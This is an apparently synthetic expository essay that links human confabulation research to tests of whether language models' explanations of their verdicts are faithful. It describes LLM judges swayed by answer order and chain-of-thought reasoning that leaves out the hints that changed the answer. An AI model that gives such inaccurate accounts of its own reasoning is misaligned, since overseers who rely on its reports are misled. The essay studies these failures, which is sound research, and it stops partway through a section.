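# Human confabulation and the testing of AI models' explanations of their own verdicts

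## What it means for an explanation to match its verdict

People often give fluent, sincere explanations for a choice that are not based on what caused it. Psychologists call this confabulation. Since the 1970s they have demonstrated it in experiments, often by influencing a person's choice without the person noticing and then asking for reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem. Users ask them to judge which of two answers is better, whether an act is wrong or which candidate fits a job, and when users ask why, the models produce fluent, confident explanations. Researchers can test whether those explanations describe what happened inside the model, and the experiments on people suggest ways to do so.

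Suppose a company has two draft replies, one short and one long, for a help page on why bread goes stale. An engineer pastes both into a prompt, the short one first, and asks a language model which is better. (Researchers call a language model that grades or compares texts an LLM judge.) The model picks the short reply and writes that it is the more accurate of the two. When the engineer reverses the order, the model picks the long reply and praises its accuracy. The same pattern appears in twenty repeats of each order, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

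The model's choice of a reply is its verdict, a term that covers any judgment or choice by a person or model. What it writes about accuracy is its self-explanation, the account a person or model gives of why it reached its verdict. The order of the replies is a cue, a feature that the experimenter adds or changes and that should not affect the verdict. Real models can also be swayed by order. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of how models explain their multiple-choice answers, subtracts a baseline from its main measurement because models already lean towards early options.

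### Plausible, faithful, grounded

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. Both of the model's explanations are plausible, since accuracy is a sensible reason to prefer one reply to another, and someone who saw only one run would find nothing to object to. An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually drove the verdict. The model's explanations appear unfaithful, because the verdict changed when the order of the replies changed, even though their accuracy stayed the same.

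Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating these two properties and warned that this could cause harm. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argued that experiments should not use human opinion of an explanation to measure its faithfulness, because people who could see whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

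An explanation can also be useful without matching its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the outputs with highlighted words, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

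They also argue that faithfulness should come in degrees, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. The bread case shows why that is reasonable. If the engineer had added a third reply that blamed staleness on moonlight, the model would presumably have rejected it in any position. The model would then have ruled out that reply for inaccuracy and chosen between the other two by position, so "it is more accurate" would be partly true.

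An explanation can also be faithful by luck. Suppose a second model writes "it is more accurate" after every comparison, because human reviewers so often write that. If the model rejects a long reply because it contains a factual error, this explanation is correct, but the model would have written the same thing if it had chosen by length. An explanation is grounded when it is faithful because it draws on the process that produced the verdict, and not through luck or general knowledge. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives an example of a similar problem in philosophy, in which a student ignores the teacher's explanation but gives the right answer anyway. The student does not know the answer, because the answer does not rest on the explanation.

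General knowledge is the more likely problem in practice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, had models choose products on behalf of fictitious characters and then state how much weight each feature carried. Before any special training, all but the smallest of the models reported these weights better than chance. The researchers suspect that the models relied on common sense. A model that has learned that buyers dislike noisy washing machines can choose a quiet one and report a preference for quiet without basing the report on that choice. So they trained the models on randomly generated preferences, where common sense doesn't help.

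Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word introspection for a self-report that is both faithful and grounded. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require an accurate report that is caused by the internal state it describes. They count a model as introspecting when it works out its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, from text it has just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that this definition would also cover someone who answers by reading a thermometer, which any bystander could do. It requires privileged access, meaning information about one's own states or processes that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. An observer control tests for this by comparing the self-report with such an outsider's guess. *Emergent Introspective Awareness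 in Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter still, requiring that the internal state shape the report by an internal route and not through anything the model has written.

### Confabulation, lying, error and rationalisation

The idea of confabulation comes from clinical psychiatry. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who gave mistaken accounts that they believed were correct, which he called "pseudo-reminiscences". Bonhoeffer, Wernicke and others later used the present name, according to *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011). Kopelman (2023), *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a patient who confabulated in this way. He had spent about ten weeks in a central London hospital, but said he had been there two days and that it was somewhere near the coast of Essex. He also said that his brother,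 who was visiting him every week, now lived abroad and that they had long been out of touch.

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) discusses another patient, Henry, who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. When asked how he had four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was false. The adoption story is a kind of self-explanation, because Henry offered it to make sense of his earlier claim when a question cast doubt on it. He believed what he said, so he was not lying, which would require knowing that the account was untrue or unsupported and meaning to deceive.

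Writers on the subject have since widened the term to cover healthy people, such as the participants in a well-known experiment who chose among identical stockings largely by position and then cited qualities like softness or colour. Bortolotti uses that set-up to pull apart several things that sound identical. Imagine three shoppers who each take the rightmost pair and each say that they took it because it was the brightest:

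- Sylvia did believe it was the brightest, and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself, so this is honest error.
- Roberto chose by position without knowing it. He is confabulating.
- Swati also chose by position, but she took the question as a request for a good reason, and she gave one. She is justifying her choice and makes no claim about how she arrived at it.

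The model in the bread case could resemble any of them. Perhaps it internally rates a reply as more accurate when that reply comes first, and then chooses on that basis, as Sylvia does. Its explanation would then leave out the position but still report a real step. Or perhaps it treats "why?" as a request to argue for the verdict, as Swati does. Reversing the order establishes that position mattered, but not how it affected the verdict.

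Swati's answer is close to rationalisation. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, gives the example of someone who walks past a beggar in icy rain, then watches a friend stop and give money. The walker decides that the beggar would only have spent it on drugs. For Jefferson, confabulation mainly serves to explain, filling a gap where the true explanation is out of reach, while rationalisation mainly serves to justify. The true explanation (it was cold, and the wallet was awkward to get at) may be available to the walker all along, but it doesn't persuade anyone, including the walker, that the walker is generous. Confabulation and rationalisation often coincide, because people want an explanation that also makes them look reasonable. Such motives are much harder to establish in a model, and calling its account sincere can mean only that nothing points to an attempt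 to deceive.

Several older definitions required a confabulation to be false. Bernecker (2017) argues in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* that this is a mistake. A patient with no access to the facts of his own life may state his correct age by chance, and his answer is still a confabulation. For Bernecker, the fault is in the claim's causal history, because a confabulated memory does not depend in the right way on the past it purports to describe. Bortolotti agrees that a confabulation can be true by accident, but holds that the fault is the claim's lack of support from the relevant evidence.

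For explanations of choices, the causal reading is more useful because it gives experimenters something to test. On this reading, confabulation is a sincere, fluent account of one's own choice that is not based on what produced the choice, whether or not the account is true. The stopped-clock model therefore confabulates even when its explanation is correct.

### How a model produces a verdict and an explanation

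A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it works from its context, which consists of the instructions, the two replies about bread and whatever the model has written so far. It converts this text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers at a given moment are called activations, and they represent what the model is processing. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

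In the bread case, the verdict can depend on a single token, "short" or "long". Suppose the probabilities are 60 percent for "short" and 40 percent for "long". A random draw then decides which word appears, and the visible text doesn't show how close the probabilities were.

Now the engineer asks why. The model repeats the same cycle many times, with its own verdict now in the context. Eftekharizadeh stresses that this is a separate computation, and that nothing guarantees it uses the representation that drove the decision. It might, because later steps can draw on the activations from earlier text, so whatever tipped the verdict can also influence the wording of the explanation. But the model can write a good paragraph without that influence, and a person given the same page could write much the same one. The context already holds two replies, the word "short" and a request for reasons,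 and training on a vast amount of human writing has taught the model what reasons people give for preferring one text to another.

An explanation's omissions are also hard to interpret. If it never mentions position, the computation behind it may or may not have used position. As Eftekharizadeh points out, the transcript looks the same either way.

### Before the verdict or after it

An explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. In one condition of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), models filled in a form with a slot for the answer and, below it, a slot for the explanation. A reader who sees both at once can easily forget that the model wrote the answer first.

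A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. If the engineer tells the model to compare the replies step by step before choosing, the comparison is already in the context when the model generates the verdict token, and it can change the verdict. But the model may already lean towards the top reply before it writes anything, and then write a comparison that supports that choice. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that a model constructs to rationalise a predetermined answer, so reasoning can be post-hoc even when it comes before the answer.

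Which of these happens seems to depend on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave two-option questions to five small open models and tried to predict each final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. When the question was whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, the predictions scored 0.988 or better for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction they scored between 0.69 and 0.88, and the written reasoning mattered more, raising the largest model's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent.

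On the anachronism questions, however, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most a fifth of the answers, while replacing it with an argument for the wrong answer changed more than half in every model. Reasoning that made little difference as the model wrote it could evidently make a large difference once the experimenters altered it. Showing that a chain of thought can change a verdict is therefore weak evidence that it did so in a given case.

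### Why the account alone does not settle it

Fluency and confidence do not show where an account came from. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a CT scan and told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story was coherent and fairly ordinary, and MG believed it.

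The same difficulty arises with models. Chacón Sartori had a model explain its attempts to speed up computer code and to tune the training of a neural network. The explanations were orderly in both tasks, but the stated hypotheses matched the measured changes 41 percent of the time for the code and 90 percent of the time for the network. These explanations concerned outside systems, but models' reports about themselves are no easier to interpret. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. After the models used a tool whose description promised relief but which did nothing for the task, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. Szeider leaves open whether the reports were unfaithful or tracked some internal state that the description had altered,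 since the ratings fit either possibility.

The engineer learned more than the radiologist because running the replies in reverse order gave evidence about the cause that was independent of the explanation. Experimenters can get such evidence in several ways. They can plant a cue in hundreds of comparisons and compute the acknowledgement rate, which is the share of explanations that mention the cue among the verdicts it changed. They can secretly swap the outcome of a person's choice. People who accept the swapped outcome, and often justify it, show choice blindness, though some may notice the swap and say nothing, which researchers call covert detection. The equivalent for a model is misattribution, which means telling it that it gave a verdict it did not give. Experimenters can also remove the factor that the explanation names and check whether the verdict stays the same, or look for the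 cause directly in the model's activations.

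## How people misreport the causes of their judgments

Much of the research on confabulation in healthy people goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, people who are asked why they chose or disliked something infer a likely cause, much as a stranger would, but the inference feels to them like introspection. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) counted 2,633 citations of the article by May 2006 but found no research programme that continued its experiments. Critics had attacked nearly every step of the argument, and the debate had stalled.

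### Stockings, detergent and a disliked teacher

The best-known experiment in the article was partly an accident. The researchers were testing whether the smell of clothes affected shoppers' opinions of them, and found that position did instead. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row and explain their choice. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no, and many seemed to think they had misheard the question or that the interviewer was mad. A companion study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found a preference for items on the right.

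In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things on request, such as a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it or they liked the box.

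When the researchers asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. For each of the eight target words, they estimated how many students the cue had influenced by comparing students who had learned the pair with students who had not. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by that estimate. Accurate reports would have given about 100 percent, but the results ranged from 0 to 244 percent. For some words, nobody reported the cue's influence, and for others, far more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected.

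People can also get cause and effect backwards. Participants in a third study watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most people who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Participants denied that their feelings about the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

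Other participants reported influences that did not exist. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, and average ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 percent of the students who read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

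Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older work, including an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier then wandered past and casually set a cord moving, and people typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, just under a third of them mentioned the moving cord. All of those who had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had established was useless, credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

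Nisbett and Wilson told their readers that they had largely chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these studies are not a fair sample of human self-explanation. They added that they had chosen badly, since their own predictions of the factors' effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The studies can establish that people make such errors, but they are little help in estimating how often people make them in ordinary life.

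### The theory of shared causal beliefs

Nisbett and Wilson based their theory on the fact that the errors were not random. They proposed that people explain a judgment by considering how plausible it is that a particular kind of cause would produce that kind of response, rather than by consulting a memory of making the judgment. People assess plausibility using explicit rules (stopping because the light has changed), unspoken assumptions from their culture (flowers please the person who receives them), or observations about themselves (a bad round of golf makes me grouchy). In an unfamiliar case, people may look for a cause that resembles the effect in meaning.

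Suppose a friend says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that she asked herself why people in general enjoy parties and found a sensible answer. She may have used private information only to check quickly that the people she most dislikes weren't there.

The same account fits the experiments. Shoppers cite a stocking's weave rather than its place on the table because only the weave is a good reason to like it. People say a detergent came to mind because it is famous, which is a plausible explanation. They credit a weight on a string, rather than a moving cord, with giving them the idea of a pendulum because the weight looks like the better clue.

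People will often identify the causes of their judgments correctly. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and no other plausible cause competes with it. If a stranger walks up and hits you, for example, you will correctly say that you dislike him because he hit you, since you noticed the blow and know that people dislike those who hit them. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to fail with what they called the mechanics of judgment, such as the order or position of the options or the contrast with the previous item. They also expected people to overlook causes that involve something not happening. For example, a colleague's never saying hello may lead us to sense that he dislikes us, without our recognizing that this is why.

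Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory by asking women to assess an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each detail had influenced each judgment. A separate group of observers read only a one-line summary of each detail and guessed what influence it would have.

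The table gives the correlations, in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants accurately reported what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but observers who had never judged the applicant gave almost the same answers, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Both groups could draw on the common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. The participants' reports were faithful, but there was no sign that they were grounded. On the other three qualities, participants had almost no idea what had affected their judgments, and the observers did no better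 or worse.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that psychologists should stop treating a correct report as proof of awareness. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than the report of an observer who knew the general situation. One can accept this test, the observer control, without accepting the rest of their theory, and still expect people to pass it.

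### Split brains and moral dumbfounding

People often cite two other bodies of research in support of the same conclusion. One concerns patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had treated it by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Experimenters could then show a picture to only one half. In most people the left half controls speech and the right hand, and the right half controls the left hand.

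Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which went with the snow. Only the left half could speak, and it had not seen the snow. When the experimenters asked him to explain his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

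This is an unusually clear case of confabulation, because the experimenters knew why the left hand had chosen the shovel and knew that the speaking half of the brain lacked that information. Gazzaniga and LeDoux report that the patient stated the chicken shed explanation as a fact, not a guess. His answer also illustrates the mechanism Nisbett and Wilson proposed, since he found an ordinary connection between the things he could see.

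The case's implications for people with intact brains are much less clear, because the surgery cut the connection through which the speaking half of the brain might have learned the reason. Johansson and colleagues object more generally to arguments from clinical patients. Such patients often say things that anyone can check and find implausible, whereas Nisbett and Wilson believed that healthy people confabulate plausibly. To find confabulation in healthy people, researchers need to know what a genuine report looks like, and they cannot learn this from the clinical cases.

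The other body of research is on moral dumbfounding, a phrase Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy coined in an unpublished but widely read manuscript of 2000, *Moral Dumbfounding*. Their interviewers told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most students said at once that this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they said the pair would be hurt, the interviewer pointed out that nobody had been. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept the verdict, and eventually said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

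The reasons a student gives before admitting "I can't explain it" may be confabulated, though the admission itself is not. If the verdict had been based on the danger of birth defects, it should have weakened once that danger was ruled out. Haidt took the verdict's persistence as evidence that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions and that people search for reasons afterwards.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the interviewers had not really removed people's reasons for condemning the act. Many participants in their own study didn't believe that the siblings in the story came to no harm, and thought that such an act would probably damage the relationship. Others held that incest is wrong because it breaks a moral rule, whether or not it causes harm. When the researchers set both groups aside, hardly anyone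 was left who condemned the act without a reason.

The reply weakens Haidt's case considerably, but Cillian McHugh and colleagues pointed out in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that one's verdict rests on it. When they counted a reason only if people stated it unprompted and applied it consistently in other cases, some dumbfounding returned. The siblings may therefore be a poor example for either side, because people who look dumbfounded may be relying on a reason they put badly, and people who tick a reason on a form may have first thought of it when they saw the form.

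### From mistaken reports to a lack of access

None of these experiments directly shows that people cannot observe their own mental processes. To get from the results to that conclusion takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A factor that the experimenters controlled changed people's judgments.
2. People did not name that factor when asked, and often denied that it had mattered.
3. If they had been able to observe the process behind their judgment, they would have named it.
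4. Outsiders with no access to the process gave much the same explanations.
5. So people's explanations come from shared beliefs about causes, and people have little or no direct access to the processes themselves.

Critics have found something wrong with every step.

**Did the factor change this person's judgment?** Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that participants have no access to. In the word-pair experiment, for example, of 100 students who had learned the relevant pair, about 20 would give the target word, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. A student who gives the word and denies any influence therefore has an even chance of being right. Nobody can tell which students are mistaken, because the effect can be detected only as a difference between groups.

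Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that participants cannot remember why they behaved differently from people in another experimental condition, because they never made that comparison. Similarly, each shopper saw one row of stockings and chose once, and the tendency to choose stockings on the right appears only when all the choices are combined.

This objection limits what the experiments show about any one person, but it does not invalidate the experiments. If position swayed even a minority of the shoppers, and nearly all the shoppers denied it, some of those denials were false. The engineer who got the two replies about bread avoided this problem by showing the same model both orders.

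Smith and Miller also suspected that some participants were right and the psychologists wrong. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson cite, participants swallowed a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. The researchers told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, and these people tolerated four times as much current as people who could attribute their symptoms only to the shocks. Supposedly, they tolerated more because they attributed their symptoms to the pill. Yet only 3 of the 12 whom the researchers interviewed said they had done so. A typical answer was that the participant might have got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

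Nisbett and Wilson treat such answers as failures of self-knowledge. Smith and Miller noted that this conveniently protects the psychologists' theory when people behave as it predicts but don't report the thoughts it predicts. The thoughts may never have occurred. Nisbett and Wilson had already argued that, whatever people were thinking, something about the instructions changed their behaviour, and they didn't mention the instructions. That is a fair answer, but it changes the claim from participants missing a thought they had to participants missing a cause of their behaviour.

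Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the researchers in the stocking experiment asked about the wrong thing. They imagine a shopper who examines the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, this shopper always chooses the one on the far right. Position matters only because it determines the order of inspection. The shopper has compared quality at every step, so can reasonably answer "quality" and deny having chosen by position. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views four flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced the decision.

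Newell and Shanks credit the underlying point to Smith and Miller. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers might hold off on the early garments in favour of later ones, but they never asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. Without that question, the experiment can't show that the shoppers were unaware of how they had chosen.

The defence is only partly successful. A shopper who follows this rule has learned only that the last pair is no worse than the others, not that it is the best. If she then praises its weave, she has left out the step that decided her choice. It is also not known whether the shoppers used the rule. According to Newell and Shanks, a later report by Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that people went through the stockings from left to right, but that is compatible with other ways of choosing.

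The experiment is also limited because the pairs of stockings were identical. Nobody could have had a good reason for preferring one pair, and anyone who named a superior quality was wrong about the stockings. The experiment is therefore useful for detecting invented reasons, but it is a poor test of how well people report reasons they do have.

People may also have had motives to hide what they knew. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) made similar criticisms across the studies, arguing that the results don't hold up when you consider what participants thought the experimenter wanted to hear.

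Ericsson and Simon's reply depends on a distinction between reporting a thought and reporting a cause. On their model, people can report what they are attending to now, and what they attended to a moment ago if they still remember it. When asked about something they never attended to, they have nothing to remember, so they infer an answer. On this account, the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were likely to produce wrong answers. The students who read *Rabbit, Run*, for example, had to say how a passage had changed the impact of the scene, but none of them had felt the impact of the other version, so they could not remember a difference between the two.

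People report far more accurately when experimenters ask about their current thoughts. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated the rule they were following before placing each card. Their placements contradicted the stated rule in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also reexamined Maier's experiment with the cords. The people who failed to mention the hint were those who said the solution came to them in a single step. Perhaps the thought of the moving cord passed too quickly for them to remember it.

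The two sides therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. Ericsson and Simon accept that people infer causes when they have no relevant memory to report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own sensations, plans and focus of attention, and even some intermediate results of their thinking. They call all of this "content" and deny only that people have access to "process".

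Nisbett and Wilson never say where content stops and process begins. An acquaintance told them that he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that the uncle's surname is only an intermediate result and that he still can't say how he remembered it. By that standard, anything a person can report counts as content. This is one reason to take seriously Smith and Miller's charge that Nisbett and Wilson's claim, as stated, cannot be falsified. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs one by one but not why she favoured the later ones.

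Participants who remember what influenced them will agree with observers who guess from common belief whenever that belief is true. The near-perfect agreement about the applicant's intelligence is therefore weak evidence that participants were guessing. The other three judgments are stronger evidence, because the two groups made similar mistakes on them, and people who share a mistake probably got it from the same source.

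Even so, the correlations compare averages, and only over five details. If one participant held the spilled coffee against the applicant, another found it endearing, and both reported this accurately, the two would cancel out in the averages, hiding their self-knowledge. Smith and Miller argued that the original study had used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which participants explained their judgments better than observers could, and research from 2025 adds evidence that people often know how they chose.

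Nisbett and Wilson allowed that experts such as stockbrokers can say roughly how they weigh information, but only because they remember their training. They suggested that a broker's description of how a neighbouring broker weighs information might predict the first broker's judgments just as well as his description of himself does. Newell and Shanks describe a relevant study in which general practitioners decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. The researchers estimated statistically how much weight each doctor gave to factors such as age and cholesterol. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts of such weights, one their own and the rest from colleagues, and picked the three that seemed most familiar. They included their own chart 48 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. General medical training would not help a doctor tell one colleague's habits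 from another's, so the doctors had some knowledge of their own judgments that did not come from that training.

### Which conclusions survive

The evidence does not support the claim that people have no access to the processes behind their judgments. The claim relies on an undefined notion of process, on questions that people could not have answered from memory, and on the finding that people explain their own judgments no better than observers do, which later experiments have contradicted. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their studies could not show that people are never accurate.

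Newell and Shanks go much further. They hold that a fair test of awareness must ask about information relevant to the decision, ask promptly, give people good cues for remembering and avoid pressures that distort only the report. Applying these standards to the areas of decision research they review, they find little convincing evidence of unconscious influence. That conclusion is also too strong, because a badly designed test of awareness does not show that people were aware. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has demonstrated an intelligent unconscious but deny that this rules out unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) add that, given how minds are likely to be built, we should expect that the ability to do something will not always come with the ability to report on it.

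The evidence that healthy people confabulate holds up fairly well against the criticism. Maier's participants credited a hint that helped no one and denied that the effective hint had helped them. People who watched the cold teacher blamed his accent for their dislike of him, though people who watched the warm version heard the same accent and liked it. What either group could have remembered is disputable, but both went beyond what they remembered and gave a definite cause that was wrong. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts this as much as Nisbett and Wilson's does.

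The theory of shared causal beliefs still explains where such answers come from when memory fails, though it doesn't explain every answer. The observer control also still works as a test, even though people sometimes pass it. Peter White, who reviewed the debate ten years later, warned against reading too much into the result, because a report's accuracy need not reflect how much introspection went into it. A person can correctly remember what she was thinking and still draw the wrong conclusion about what influenced her.

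Smith and Miller recommended asking under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they have it at all. A reasonable place to start is Nisbett and Wilson's list of likely failures, which has order and position near the top. Johansson and colleagues instead changed the outcome of the choice by secretly swapping photographs of faces, so that people explained a choice they had never made.

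## Hidden influences that models leave out of their explanations

The stocking experiment can be run on language models with little change, as the bread case showed. An experimenter changes the order or labels of two texts, but not the texts themselves. If the verdict changes, the experimenter checks whether the explanation mentions the order or the labels.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, express the ideal behind this test in two formulas. They call a judge cue-invariant if it satisfies both:

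Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E(φ(e) | X, C) = E(φ(e) | X)

X stands for the texts, C for the cue, r for the verdict and e for the explanation. The formula for the verdict means that, for the same texts, each verdict has the same probability whatever the cue. In the formula for the explanation, φ is any measurable property, such as length or the number of references to accuracy, and E is its average, which must also stay the same whatever the cue.

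A judge can violate the formula for the explanation even when its explanation is honest. Suppose the label "written by an expert" sways a judge's verdict, and its explanation acknowledges this. The explanation mentions an expert only because of the label, so it has changed along with the verdict. The formulas describe a judge that ignores irrelevant cues. Researchers need the acknowledgement rate to find out whether a judge discloses the irrelevant cues that sway it.

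### Working out an acknowledgement rate

Suppose the engineer with the two replies about bread collects 200 such pairs. Swapping the order of the replies reverses the model's verdict on 50 pairs, and 2 of the 50 explanations it writes after the swap mention order. The acknowledgement rate is 2 ÷ 50, or 4 percent.

Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because the software picks words partly at random. To estimate how many, the engineer reruns all 200 pairs without changing anything, and 10 verdicts reverse. If chance caused about as many reversals when the order changed, order caused about 40 of the 50. Assuming both mentions belong to those 40, the corrected rate is 2 ÷ (50 − 10), or 5 percent.

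The correction is small here because the model's verdicts are fairly consistent across identical reruns. If those reruns had reversed 40 verdicts, order would have accounted for only about 10, and the same two mentions would have given a rate of 20 percent. Sampling error is a bigger concern in this example, because 2 mentions out of 50 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 14 percent.

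The engineer should also read the other 150 explanations, from the cases where order made no difference to the verdict. If 6 of them mention order, that is the same 4 percent as among the changed verdicts. The two mentions among the changed verdicts would then be poor evidence that the model had noticed that order had affected its verdicts.

Reruns also answer much of Smith and Miller's objection to the experiments on people, which was that a difference between groups doesn't show which individuals the cue affected. A shopper who sees the stockings again will remember the first time, but a model starts each run afresh, so the engineer can run a single pair 20 times in each order. If the model prefers the short reply 18 times when it comes first and 6 times when it comes second, about 12 of the 18 verdicts depended on its coming first. Nobody can tell which 12, but the estimate is for one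 model and one pair rather than a group. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model's reasoning from different points to find where an unmentioned hint begins to shift the answers.

The model sees only one order in each run, so, like the shopper, it can't compare orders to learn that order mattered. It could report the influence only if its own processing somehow registered it.

Many studies set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable word. Identical reruns then give almost the same output, which hides how close a verdict was. If two possible verdicts had probabilities of 51% and 49%, any trivial change to the prompt could flip the result. At temperature zero, adding a blank line to the prompt would therefore be a better control than rerunning it unchanged.

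### Hints in exam questions

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, such as worked examples whose right answers followed a pattern of positions, or an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

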